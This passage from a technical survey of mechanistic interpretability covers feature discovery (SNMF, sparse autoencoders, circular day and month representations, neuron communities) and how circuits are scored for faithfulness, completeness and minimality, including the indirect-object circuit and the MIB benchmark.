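A score of 0 means that the feature does not distinguish the two sets. If the averages are 0.30 and 0.10, the score is log 3, or 1.10 with natural logarithms. Averages of 0.03 and 0.01 give the same score, so a report should give the averages as well as their ratio.

More than three quarters of the SNMF features had positive scores in most of the layers tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average score ranged from 2.99 in the first layer to 0.48 in the last. SNMF generally matched or beat large public SAEs, and it beat small SAEs trained on the same data. The pattern was similar in GPT-2 Small.

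The comparison with public SAEs may favour SNMF, because the SAE latents' descriptions came from Neuronpedia. Puri and colleagues found that better descriptions of the same latents raised their scores considerably. The neutral sentences are also an easy test because they include no near misses.

Steering tests whether the feature affects what the model writes. Shafran and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B the prompt "I think that" and amplified one feature while the model continued the text. They tried seven strengths, each with the feature and its negative, and collected eight continuations per setting. GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations from 0 to 2 for how clearly they expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 for fluency. The combined score is the harmonic mean

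2cf / (c + f)

where c is the concept rating and f the fluency rating. A strong push that gives c = 2 and f = 0.5 scores only 0.8, because the harmonic mean stays close to the lower rating. Each feature keeps the result from its best setting.

SNMF steered better than both kinds of SAE in every layer tested. It often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activations on neutral sentences from the average on sentences about the concept. That is a strong result for a method without labels, although the combined scores were low. Llama's averages ran from 0.10 in the first layer to 0.45 in layer 23, out of a possible 2. Taking the best of 14 settings also raises the score of a useless feature, so a good control would test random groups of 143 neurons at the same 14 settings and keep each group's best score.

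These experiments were small. SNMF learned from 200 sentences about 20 concepts and used at most 400 features in the main comparisons. An SAE with 100 latents is hard to train on so little text, so the comparison at equal size favours SNMF. Barez and colleagues conclude that this kind of factorisation competes with SAEs on small tests, but that systematic large-scale comparisons remain limited.

### The neurons that weekdays share

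Each column of Z lists the neurons in one feature, so a researcher can count the neurons that two features share. Shafran and colleagues did this for the days of the week in GPT-2 and found that all seven features shared a core of neurons. The five working days shared additional neurons, as did Saturday and Sunday, and each day also had some neurons of its own.

They tested this pattern by amplifying the neurons in GPT-2 Large and measuring how the logit of each day's name changed. A logit is the raw score a model gives to a token before converting the scores into probabilities.

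| Neurons amplified | Change for the matching day | Change for the other days |
|---|---|---|
| Shared core | | +4.7 to +6.0 for all seven |
| Monday only | +2.0 | −1.2 to −0.1 |
| Tuesday only | +0.5 | −3.3 to −2.2 |
| Thursday only | +4.5 | −1.7 to +0.6 |
| Saturday only | +2.4 | −0.7 to +0.7 |

The core neurons promote all seven days, while the neurons exclusive to each day mainly distinguish it from the rest. These exclusive neurons lowered the other days' logits in 40 of 42 cases. If researchers scored the core neurons one at a time, they would find "weekday" neurons but not the combination that produces "Thursday".

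Factorising Z again, with fewer features, merges narrow features into broader ones. To test whether the broad features have the effects of the narrow ones, Shafran and colleagues took the tokens that each narrow feature promoted most and calculated what share the broad feature also promoted. The share was 46% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 5% for unrelated features, and 37% in Gemma-2-2B, compared with almost none for unrelated features.

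### Features that need two dimensions

SNMF gives each day its own direction, but the directions can also form a shape that has a meaning as a whole. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in order around a circle. A circle needs two coordinates. With Monday at the rightmost point, they are

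| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First axis | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Second axis | 0 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.43 | −0.43 | −0.97 | −0.78 |

A researcher who scored the axes separately would find little meaning in either, because the first gives Tuesday and Sunday the same value and the second puts Monday between Thursday and Friday. Calculations with days also need both axes. Wednesday and Saturday are both at −0.22 on the first axis, but adding two days to Wednesday gives Friday, at −0.90, while adding two days to Saturday gives Monday, at 1.00. The new value on the first axis therefore cannot be calculated from the old one alone.

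Any set of two-dimensional points has two coordinates, so Engels and colleagues needed a way to tell a real two-dimensional feature from two ordinary features side by side. They call a feature reducible if some rotation of the axes, together with a shift, splits it into parts a and b that meet one of two conditions. Either the parts are statistically independent, or the feature is a mixture of cases in which the parts are not active together. Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so two scores measure how close they come:

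S = min I(a; b)

M = max P(|v·f + c| < ε √E[(v·f + c)²])

S is the separability index. I(a; b) is the mutual information, the number of bits that one part provides about the other, and the minimum is over all rotations. M, the mixture index, is the largest share of points f that fit inside a narrow band around a straight line. v and c set the line's direction and position, and ε, typically 0.1, sets the band's width. A feature that cannot be split has a high S and a low M.

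In the toy layer, neurons A and B place the four kinds of image on a square. A and B are independent, so S is 0. A line along one side of the square contains half of the points, so M is 0.5. Seven equally common days on a perfect circle have an S of 1.95 bits, and a line can pass through only two of them, so M is 2/7, or 0.29. The test correctly splits the square and keeps the circle whole, but it splits the square into the polysemantic neurons A and B, so it can show that a feature has parts without showing that those parts are monosemantic.

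To find candidates, Engels and colleagues grouped GPT-2's SAE latents by the similarity of their directions and ranked 1,000 groups by (1 − M) × S. The circles for days, months and years came 9th, 28th and 15th. A second way of combining the scores moved months down to 105th. Most of the other high-ranking groups had no obvious meaning, and the researchers could not tell whether they had failed to interpret these groups or whether few such features exist. They also acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical and leaves out how the model uses a feature.

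They separately tested whether the models use the circle to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they moved the representation of the day to another day's point on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations with those from a prompt about that other day.

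### Latents that cover part of a curve

SAEs tend to break up such shapes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied curved arrangements of colours, temperatures, years and other ordered concepts in Llama-3.1-8B. Individual latents usually covered only part of a curve. For years, some latents fired on a particular final digit, while others indicated the decade. An accurate description of one of these latents could therefore fail to show that the years form a curve.

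Their group measure, restricted R², is the share of the variation along a curve that a small set of latents can reconstruct:

R² = 1 − Σ|x − x̂|² / Σ|x − x̄|²

where x is an activation, x̂ is its reconstruction from the chosen latents alone, and x̄ is the average activation. The researcher adds the most helpful latent at each step and plots R² against the size of the set. If an SAE represented a circle compactly, the curve would level off after a few latents. In practice it levelled off well beyond the number of dimensions that the concept occupied, so the SAEs had spread each concept over many partly redundant latents.

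### Choosing which units to cluster

Latents that cover different parts of a curve can point in quite different directions and seldom fire together, which makes them hard to group. Bhalla and colleagues compared five measures of similarity on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperatures. Grouping by direction, as Engels and colleagues had done, failed to separate the three concepts. The two best measures used co-activation. One was the probability that one latent fires given that another does, and the other came from an Ising model, a tool from physics for describing how many on-off units influence one another:

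p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

Here sᵢ is 1 if latent i fires and −1 if it does not, and hᵢ accounts for how often it fires overall. Jᵢⱼ measures the direct link between two latents after accounting for all the others. A strongly negative J is as informative as a strongly positive one, because latents that cover different parts of the same curve tend not to fire together. The test covered only nine latents, but the same method also found a group that nobody had looked for, which tracks the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements.

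Clustering always produces groups, so the groups need to be scored. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) clusters SAE latents and rates the clusterings on how well descriptions fit the groups and how many groups have redundant descriptions. These measures help to choose the number of groups, but they do not show that a group's members work together.

Switching off a whole group of neurons gives more direct evidence. *NEAT* (2025) does this with groups found by k-means. It clusters the neurons using a single number for each neuron, how strongly it is linked to a concept, so neurons in the same group may have nothing else in common.

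In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) adapted the Ising method to attention heads and compared the damage from removing each group with that from removing five random groups of the same size. In the two ordinary models, removing the groups did more damage than removing random ones, though one of these tests is weak because the model was right only 1% of the time before Xu removed any heads. In a mixture-of-experts model, the clusters matched known types of head three standard deviations better than clusters from randomly divided data did, yet removing the chosen group improved the model's predictions. Units that reliably fire together therefore don't necessarily perform a shared function.

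### Grouping neurons by their influence on predictions

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, group neurons that matter for the same predictions, whether or not their activations look alike. For each of ten million prompts, they estimated the influence of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B at the last token as

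|h × ∂ log p / ∂h|

where h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the model's top prediction. They kept the five most influential neurons in each layer, linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would predict, and split the resulting network into communities of up to 128 neurons.

A community explains a prompt if it passes three tests in some set of the layers it spans. Setting its neurons to zero must change the model's predictions by a KL divergence of at least 0.7. Setting the other neurons in those layers to zero must change the predictions by at most 0.2. Setting both groups to zero must change the predictions by at least 0.7. Without this third test, a community would trivially pass the second in layers that the prediction does not need. A few neurons that are influential on more than a fifth of prompts stay on in all three tests.

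After "an", one community of six neurons in six layers promotes words that begin with a vowel. On prompts that end in "an", removing the six gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually had almost no effect. Keeping only these six and four always-on neurons, out of the 86,016 in those layers, gave a median of 0.053. Removing any one of the six did almost no damage, so scores for single neurons would not have shown the group's importance.

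Communities explained 10.3% of new prompts in at least one layer, compared with 3% for a random baseline. They explained 3.3% of prompts in at least twelve layers. "Explained" has a narrow meaning here, because the attention heads and all the other layers keep working normally during the tests. The remaining prompts may also have such groups, which the method could miss because it analyzes only the last token and assigns each neuron to only one community at each level of detail.

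Researchers can also group neurons by their connections. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) first found the directions in the residual stream that carry the result of an addition in Llama-3.1-8B. It then selected the 28 neurons in layer 18 (0.2% of the layer) whose output weights point mostly along those directions. Setting these neurons to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the layer's other neurons to zero cut it only to 86%.

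The 28 neurons divide further by period. Some respond to whether the sum is odd or even, and others to its remainder after division by 5, 10 or a larger number. Each set writes to its own directions, and the sets together specify the answer. Shilov and colleagues used these neurons to check their influence formula. The 40 neurons the formula ranked highest in the layer included 61% of those known to matter for ordinary addition and 93% of those for weekdays.

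### Structure in the data and structure in the model

A pattern in the activations may come from the data and play no part in the network's computation. Suppose a network receives two numbers and processes each one separately, but in every example the two numbers are the coordinates of a point on the same circle. The activations will form a circle too. A method that analyses the activations will find this circle and may score it highly, although no step in the network depends on it.

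The weekday and month circles seem to come from the data. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) found that how often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on the time between them. It proved that word embeddings, simple models that learn only from such counts, must then place the months on a closed loop, with coordinates that are sines and cosines of the time of year. The predicted loops matched those in language models. The loops remained even when the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words also vary with the season. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extended the theory to other symmetries and used it to explain why language models place stars and planets on a sphere.

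A model can have such a shape without being able to use it. GPT-2 has the weekday circle but answered only 8 of the 49 weekday questions correctly, about as many as it would by guessing. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B has the circles and is good at such questions, but finds the answer by addition rather than by moving around the circles. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same neurons as for ordinary sums, and then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the internal result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered "February".

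This is consistent with the interventions by Engels and colleagues, who changed the day's position on the circle in early layers. The model can get the day mentioned in the question from the circle even if a later layer does the sum in another way. But a researcher who had seen only the circle would probably have guessed the wrong method for the sum.

The objection also applies to SNMF, because the same activations can have several exact factorisations. With three features, SNMF could describe the toy layer in terms of its three neurons, or in terms of cats (A + B + C), cars (A) and dogs (B). Both descriptions reproduce every activation exactly, although the cat feature in the second includes the unused neuron C. Allowing only one neuron per feature would rule out the second description, but that restriction is the researcher's choice, not a fact about the network.

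Steering gives some evidence that a network uses a feature. If adding the feature to a model's activations makes it write about the concept, later layers must be able to respond to that direction. But adding a large amount can produce effects that never occur in normal use, so it is better to replace the feature's value with its value on another real input, or to remove the feature and measure how much worse the model performs. A feature that reflects a pattern in the data can still matter to the network, because a network can learn a pattern from text and then rely on it.

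Another reply is to form the groups from more than activations. The influence formula of Shilov and colleagues includes a derivative, which is zero for neuron C. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) uses no text and splits each neuron's weight vector into parts that stand out when projected onto the vocabulary. Parameter decomposition also starts from the weights. But weights alone do not show which connections matter on real inputs, as the interference weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku illustrate. Groups found this way therefore still have to pass tests on text.

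## Scoring how well a circuit accounts for a behaviour

Claiming that a circuit produces a behaviour means claiming that its parts and connections cause the behaviour and that the rest of the network can be ignored. Researchers test this by keeping only the circuit and checking that the behaviour remains, and by removing only the circuit and checking that the behaviour disappears.

### From a task to a curve

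The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Choose a task and an output measure. For subject-verb agreement, the input might be "The parents", and the measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is".
2. Pair each input with a counterfactual input that needs the other answer, such as "The parent".
3. Choose the unit, which can be a neuron, an attention head, an SAE latent or an edge (a connection between two parts).
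4. Rank the units by attribution, an estimate of how much each one contributes to the output measure.
5. Keep the top k units and ablate the rest, replacing each activation with its average or with its value on the counterfactual input.
6. Record the output measure on new inputs, repeat for other values of k, and plot the score against circuit size.

The most direct way to rank units is to patch them one at a time and record how much the output changes. This takes a separate run for every unit, so researchers usually estimate the change from gradients. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give the formula for edge attribution patching (EAP), which scores the edge from part i to part j as

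(aᵢ − ãᵢ) · ∂z/∂hⱼ

where aᵢ and ãᵢ are part i's activations on the original and counterfactual inputs, hⱼ is the input to part j, and z is the model's output. One backward pass gives the gradients for every edge. A variant called EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between the two inputs, which helps when the output does not change in a straight line. The software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) recommends EAP-IG as the default. It also includes ACDC, a search that goes through the edges and removes each one whose loss barely changes the output measure.

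Ranking units by activation size is simpler but works poorly. Chen and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-1B with the features of a cross-layer transcoder, which can write to several later layers. When they kept 200 features per prompt, the KL divergence from the original model was 1.32 with the most active features and 0.85 with features chosen by attribution.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

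Let m(M) be the output measure for the full model, m(∅) its value with every candidate unit ablated, m(C) its value with only the circuit intact, and m(M∖C) its value with only the circuit ablated. Then

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Faithfulness is the share of the behaviour that the circuit produces by itself, so the ideal score is 1. Completeness is the share that remains when the circuit is removed, so the ideal score is 0. Because the name implies that higher is better, some papers report 1 minus this share instead.

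Suppose the full model scores 10, the fully ablated model 2, the circuit alone 8, and the model without the circuit 6. Faithfulness is (8 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 0.75, and completeness is (6 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 0.5. Half of the behaviour survives without the circuit, so other parts of the model also help produce it.

The circuit's faithfulness and the score for the rest of the model are more informative together. If every part simply added its own contribution to the output, the two scores would sum to 1, so the rest of the model would score 0.25 when the circuit scored 0.75. Here they sum to 1.25, which suggests that the circuit and the rest of the model can each make some of the same contribution. A sum below 1 suggests that they depend on each other.

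Minimality is the requirement that every part of the circuit should matter. Removing a part v from the circuit and finding no change is not enough to dismiss it, because another part may have taken over. The test is therefore whether there is some set K of other parts in the circuit for which

|m(C∖K) − m(C∖(K ∪ {v}))|

is large. If removing v lowers the circuit's score only from 8 to 7.9, but removing it after its backup lowers the score from 7.8 to 4, then v belongs in the circuit.

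### The indirect-object study

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced these criteria in *Interpretability in the Wild*, a study of GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with the recipient's name, in this case "Mary". It gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

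The researchers worked backwards from the output and found a circuit of 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice. Others use this to steer later heads, called name movers, away from the repeated name. The name movers then copy the remaining name to the output. To ablate a head, the researchers replaced its activation with its average over sentences with the same structure but three unrelated names. This removed the information about which name was repeated but kept the grammar.

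When the researchers removed all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally did little of this work had taken over. They called these heads backup name movers and added them to the circuit. This showed that faithfulness alone was not enough to judge an explanation. If a model has two identical circuits and either can produce the behaviour alone, each will have perfect faithfulness, but an explanation that mentions only one is missing half of the mechanism.

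The original completeness test is stricter than the formula above. It requires |m(C∖K) − m(M∖K)| to be small for every set K of parts of the circuit, so the circuit and the full model must score similarly when the same parts are removed from both. If K is the whole circuit, the expression becomes |m(∅) − m(M∖C)|, the absolute value of the numerator in the modern formula. The modern score therefore covers only one of the about 67 million subsets of the circuit's 26 heads.

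The circuit did well on most tests. Its logit difference was within 0.46 of the model's, so it kept 87% of the performance, and removing each head changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference for some K. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small completeness gaps. But a search that chose heads one by one to maximise the gap found subsets with gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's logit difference.

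A simpler circuit without the backup heads was about as faithful as the full one. Tests on random subsets showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, but the targeted search found similarly large gaps in both circuits. A researcher who measured only faithfulness would have had no reason to look for the backup heads.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a failure. The model relies on detecting the repeated name, so they added a sentence that repeated the other name as well. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary sentences. When the added sentence instead used the already repeated name again, the rate was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of these sentences without the circuit.

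All these scores apply only to attention heads. The MLP layers kept working throughout, and the model could not do the task when the researchers removed every MLP layer after the first.

### Parts that hide one another's importance

Backups also distort the ranking of parts by importance. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of patching the name movers and their backups in GPT-2. On the standard measure, the backups scored 0.74 and the name movers 0.14, because patching the name movers activated the backups. When the researchers held some of the later parts at their normal values so that they could not compensate, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

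Suppressing one word at a time can also make important words look unimportant within a single attention head. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between two words that carry the same information. If a researcher suppresses its attention to either word, the head's attention shifts to the other and its output stays the same, so both words appear unimportant. Edin and colleagues proved that gradients nearly vanish in this situation, and found examples of it in every input they examined. Their method, GIM, changes the gradient calculation to approximate the effect of suppressing both words at once.

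Vaidyanathan and colleagues instead patch sets of parts together. Their method, JuntaLearner, starts with large sets, finds which have the greatest effect, and gradually shrinks them until it can rank the individual parts. Chen and colleagues found that checking for interactions between parts helped most when the circuit had to be very small. With 50 features, it raised faithfulness on the indirect-object task from 0.27 to 0.30 in Llama-3.2-1B, but with 200 features it made no difference.

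### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Two methods are hard to compare if one does better with small circuits and the other with large ones. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), released in 2025, therefore summarises performance across circuit sizes. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes its circuit track, which covers identifying indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The four models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, and each is tested only on tasks where it is at least 75% accurate. Researchers submit a ranking or a set of circuits, and the benchmark scores them on private test data at nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's edges.

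The benchmark has two scores. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) calculates them as

CPR = Σⱼ (sⱼ₊₁ − sⱼ)(Fⱼ + Fⱼ₊₁)/2

CMD = Σⱼ (sⱼ₊₁ − sⱼ)(|1 − Fⱼ| + |1 − Fⱼ₊₁|)/2

where Fⱼ is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share sⱼ of the edges. High CPR and low CMD are better. The two can disagree because faithfulness can exceed 1. GPT-2, for example, has heads that push against the correct name, so a circuit that leaves them out can have a larger logit difference than the full model. The next table compares two invented rankings at three sizes.

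| Ranking | Faithfulness at 10% | At 50% | At 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Y | 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.07 | 0.37 |

Ranking X gives circuits that behave almost exactly like the model, so it scores better on CMD. Ranking Y scores better on CPR because its medium-sized circuit does the task better than the model. Arad and colleagues suggest using CPR to find parts that help a model perform well, and CMD to explain what the model does, including its mistakes.

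On CMD, the best methods have little room left to improve on the easier tasks. Arora and colleagues report these results for Llama-3.1-8B, including their own method, RelP:

| Method | Indirect object | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC, easy | ARC, challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Ranking whole parts, with integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
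| EAP | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| RelP | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Ranking edges works much better than ranking whole parts. The methods that rank edges differ only slightly, and EAP and RelP have the same average, 0.08.

CPR has kept rising. Edin and colleagues reported an average of 2.13 for GIM and 1.56 for EAP-IG, although the two were about equal on CMD. By September 2026, the method from *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) led the benchmark's public leaderboard with an average CPR of 5.6. A ranking whose circuits matched the model at every size would have a CPR of almost exactly 1, so most of a CPR of 5.6 must come from circuits whose logit difference exceeds the model's. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that JuntaLearner did better on CMD than the circuits released for the Matryoshka method. These results show progress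 in finding parts that push a model towards the right answer, but much less progress in finding circuits that behave like the model.

Both scores also give large circuits a lot of weight, because half of the size range lies between circuits with 50% of the edges and the full model. A ranking with a faithfulness of 0 at all nine sizes would still get a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, almost exactly what random rankings get, because a line is drawn from the 50% circuit up to the full model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore calculate the area on a logarithmic scale, where going from 1% to 2% of the parts counts as much as going from 50% to 100%.

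Two further measures describe the effect of removing the circuit. "Kill" is 1 minus completeness. "Net" is kill, capped at 1, minus the average damage that removing the same circuit does to other tasks. If removing a circuit destroys 90% of the model's ability to identify indirect objects and an average of 60% of its ability on other tasks, net is only 0.3, probably because the circuit contains parts that many tasks need.

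An average over prompts can also hide differences between a circuit and the full model. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* reports that Llama-3.1-8B gets 122 of the 586 public test questions in ARC's harder set wrong. A circuit could match the model's average logit difference without reproducing those errors, so the paper scores the questions the model gets right separately from those it gets wrong.

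Faithfulness scores can be misleading even when two circuits are compared directly. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits of the same size, found by the same discovery method. In 13% to 24% of the pairs, depending on the method, the circuit with the better faithfulness score, measured by KL divergence, behaved worse on held-out tests.

### Neuron circuits in Llama

The benchmark's circuits consist mostly of connections between attention heads and whole MLP layers. Arora and colleagues studied much smaller units to find out whether circuits made of neurons need to be larger than circuits made of SAE latents. They used four kinds of sentence that test subject-verb agreement, including some where another noun separates the subject from the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each kind, they ranked units on 300 pairs of sentences and scored the circuits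 on 40 others, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average activation.

Earlier comparisons with SAEs had treated the coordinates of the vector that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream as neurons, though these coordinates have no privileged basis. Arora and colleagues' first finding was that using the activations inside the MLP layer instead made the circuits in Llama-3.1-8B about 100 times smaller. This closed much of the gap between neurons and SAEs, whose dictionaries had eight times as many latents as the layer's output had dimensions.

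A better ranking method, RelP, closed the rest of the gap. The standard method, integrated gradients, moves a unit's activation in steps from its counterfactual value to its original one and averages the gradient along the way. This took ten backward passes and gave noisy results. RelP takes one backward pass and treats the attention weights, the scaling of the residual stream and part of each neuron's gate as constants, which makes the model close to linear for the given input.

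A gated neuron still multiplies two numbers that both depend on its input. If it computes (2x)(3x) and x is 2, its activation is 24. The gradient is 12x, also 24, and multiplying it by the input gives 48, twice the true value. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each such multiplication. These approximations affect only the ranking, because Arora and colleagues scored every circuit on the original model.

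With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons had almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, and about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's choice of verb. SAE latents no longer had an advantage over neurons. Unlike the neuron circuits, the SAE circuits could also include error terms, which carry whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct and have no interpretation. The main result, that activations inside the MLP give far smaller circuits than the layer's outputs, also held in two Gemma-2 models and when the ranking used no counterfactual sentences.

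The figure of 200 counts a neuron separately at each position in the sentence and excludes the attention heads, which kept working normally. There are also far more connections (edges) than neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness of 80%.

They then traced a circuit for answering two-step questions, such as which city is the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. For this question, 257 neurons passed an attribution threshold. They picked out 23 of these neurons by hand, using descriptions that Choi and colleagues had produced, and sorted them into six clusters: Dallas, Texas, states, capitals, saying a capital and saying "Austin". Earlier work had used cross-layer transcoders to find the same six clusters in a different model.

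To test the clusters, they multiplied the activations in each one by a number between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for five of the six clusters, all except the one for states. When they suppressed the Texas cluster, the model named the capital of another state. They also scaled a single neuron from the cluster for saying a capital on 50 questions of this type. On most of them, this alone changed the answer from the capital to the state.

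This is good evidence that the model goes through an intermediate step and that individual neurons take part in it, but weaker evidence that the 23 neurons are the mechanism. They are the 23 out of 257 with the most meaningful descriptions. Steering them can change the answer, but it doesn't measure how much of the behaviour would remain if everything else were ablated.

### Latent circuits in vision transformers

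*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reached a different conclusion about neurons. The study built circuits for three image models and scored the circuits on 1,500 photographs. The models were a standard vision transformer (ViT), DINOv2 and CLIP. The scores below are percentages averaged over circuit sizes, with values above 100% counted as 100%.

| Circuit | Faithfulness, ViT | Faithfulness, DINOv2 | Faithfulness, CLIP | Completeness, ViT | Causality, ViT |
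|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 24.9 | 24.7 | 25.0 | 19.0 | |
| Top-ranked neurons | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 | 5.8 | |
| Random latents | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 | 21.9 | 35.6 |
| Top-ranked latents | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 | 0.4 | 54.5 |

The latents score much higher on faithfulness. Completeness distinguishes the circuits less well, because removing even random units destroys about 80% of the behaviour.

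The results conflict less with those of Arora and colleagues than they first appear to, because the vision study builds its circuits from the residual stream. Its "neurons" are coordinates of that stream rather than units inside MLP layers, and there was little reason to expect those coordinates to be meaningful. The study shows that latents make better circuits than these coordinates, but whether they would also make better circuits than MLP neurons in these models is an open question. The ranking method matters too, since correcting noisy gradients raised the faithfulness of the ViT's neuron circuits from 26.3% to 61.4%.

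The causality measure tests the connections inside a circuit. Faithfulness and completeness depend only on the final output, so a circuit can score well on both even if a researcher has drawn the wrong arrows between its parts. To calculate causality, a researcher ablates the circuit's units in one layer and measures how much the activations of its units in a later layer fall:

causality = average of Δd/d

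where d is a later unit's normal activation and Δd is the reduction. If two later latents fall from 4 to 1 and from 2 to 1, their reductions are 75% and 50%, and causality is 62.5%. The final score is an average over layers.

The study calculates causality only for latents, because their activations are never negative. A neuron's activation could fall from 0.1 to −0.9, a reduction of 1,000%, and a few such cases would dominate the average. The measure therefore cannot be used to compare neurons with latents. The 54.5% for latents is best compared with the 35.6% for random circuits. Some of the effect may also come from copying, since the residual stream carries information from layer to layer and the study found that strongly connected latents often point in similar directions. If so, removing a latent would weaken its later copy even if no computation took place between them.

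The circuits were still useful in practice. The circuit for "freight car" included a latent for graffiti, which often appears on freight cars in the training photographs. When the researchers removed misleading latents like this for seven classes, the model got better at telling the real objects from images that showed only the misleading feature. Its average AUC on this task rose from 0.854 to 0.904, and its overall accuracy hardly changed.

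### Why average monosemanticity does not determine these scores

A layer of clean neurons does not necessarily give better circuits, as the toy layer shows. Its neurons average 0.67 on the ratio of largest to summed responses, because A and B score 0.5 and C scores 1. Three versions of the network could share this layer and differ only in how the output unit uses it. The first computes ReLU(A + B − 1), as before, the second outputs C, and the third outputs the larger of these two values. All three detect cats perfectly.

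The next table takes the output on cats as the measure and ablates neurons by setting them to 0.

| Output unit | Faithfulness of A and B | Completeness of A and B | Faithfulness of C | Completeness of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(A + B − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The larger of the two | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The neurons' activations are the same in every row, so their monosemanticity scores are too, but the circuits score anywhere from perfect to useless. Minimality also changes. In a circuit of all three neurons, C is unnecessary in the first version, and A and B are unnecessary in the second. In the third, every neuron is needed, because each one matters once its backup is removed. Circuit scores depend on the weights after the layer, which activation-based monosemanticity scores don't reflect.

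In a real model, the average also covers many neurons that play no part in the task. The circuit for subject-verb agreement uses about 200 of Llama-3.1-8B's 458,752 MLP neurons. If all 200 went from a perfect score of 1 to 0, the average for the whole model would fall by only 0.0004.

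## Checking whether a circuit's score is stable and the circuit unique

Wang and colleagues reported that their indirect-object circuit kept 87% of GPT-2's performance. That figure depends on how they tested the circuit, and the same circuit can score above 100% or below 0% when a researcher tests it differently. Even if the score is stable, another set of parts might do just as well.

### Choices that change the score

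Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identified six choices behind any such test:

- how finely to divide the model
- whether to ablate whole parts or single connections
- which value to put in place of the original activation
- at which positions in the text to do so
- whether to damage a run on the original input or repair a run on the counterfactual one
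- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else.

They compared seven earlier studies, and no two had made the same six choices.

The 87% score came from replacing whole heads with their average activations, except at the positions in the sentence where the circuit uses them. When Miller and colleagues ablated only the connections outside the circuit, the scores were substantially higher. Scores were lower when the replacement activations came from another prompt instead of an average, and when they ablated at every position. The score also rose with the number of prompts in the average. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, and the version of the test that matches this description gave a median score well over 100%.

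A circuit's score also depends on the output measure. Suppose a model can answer only "Mary" or "John". On every prompt, the right name's logit exceeds the wrong name's by 3 in the model and by 1 in the circuit. Both always choose the right name, so the circuit keeps 100% of the accuracy. But it keeps only 51% of the difference in probability and 33% of the logit difference, and its KL divergence from the model is 0.17.

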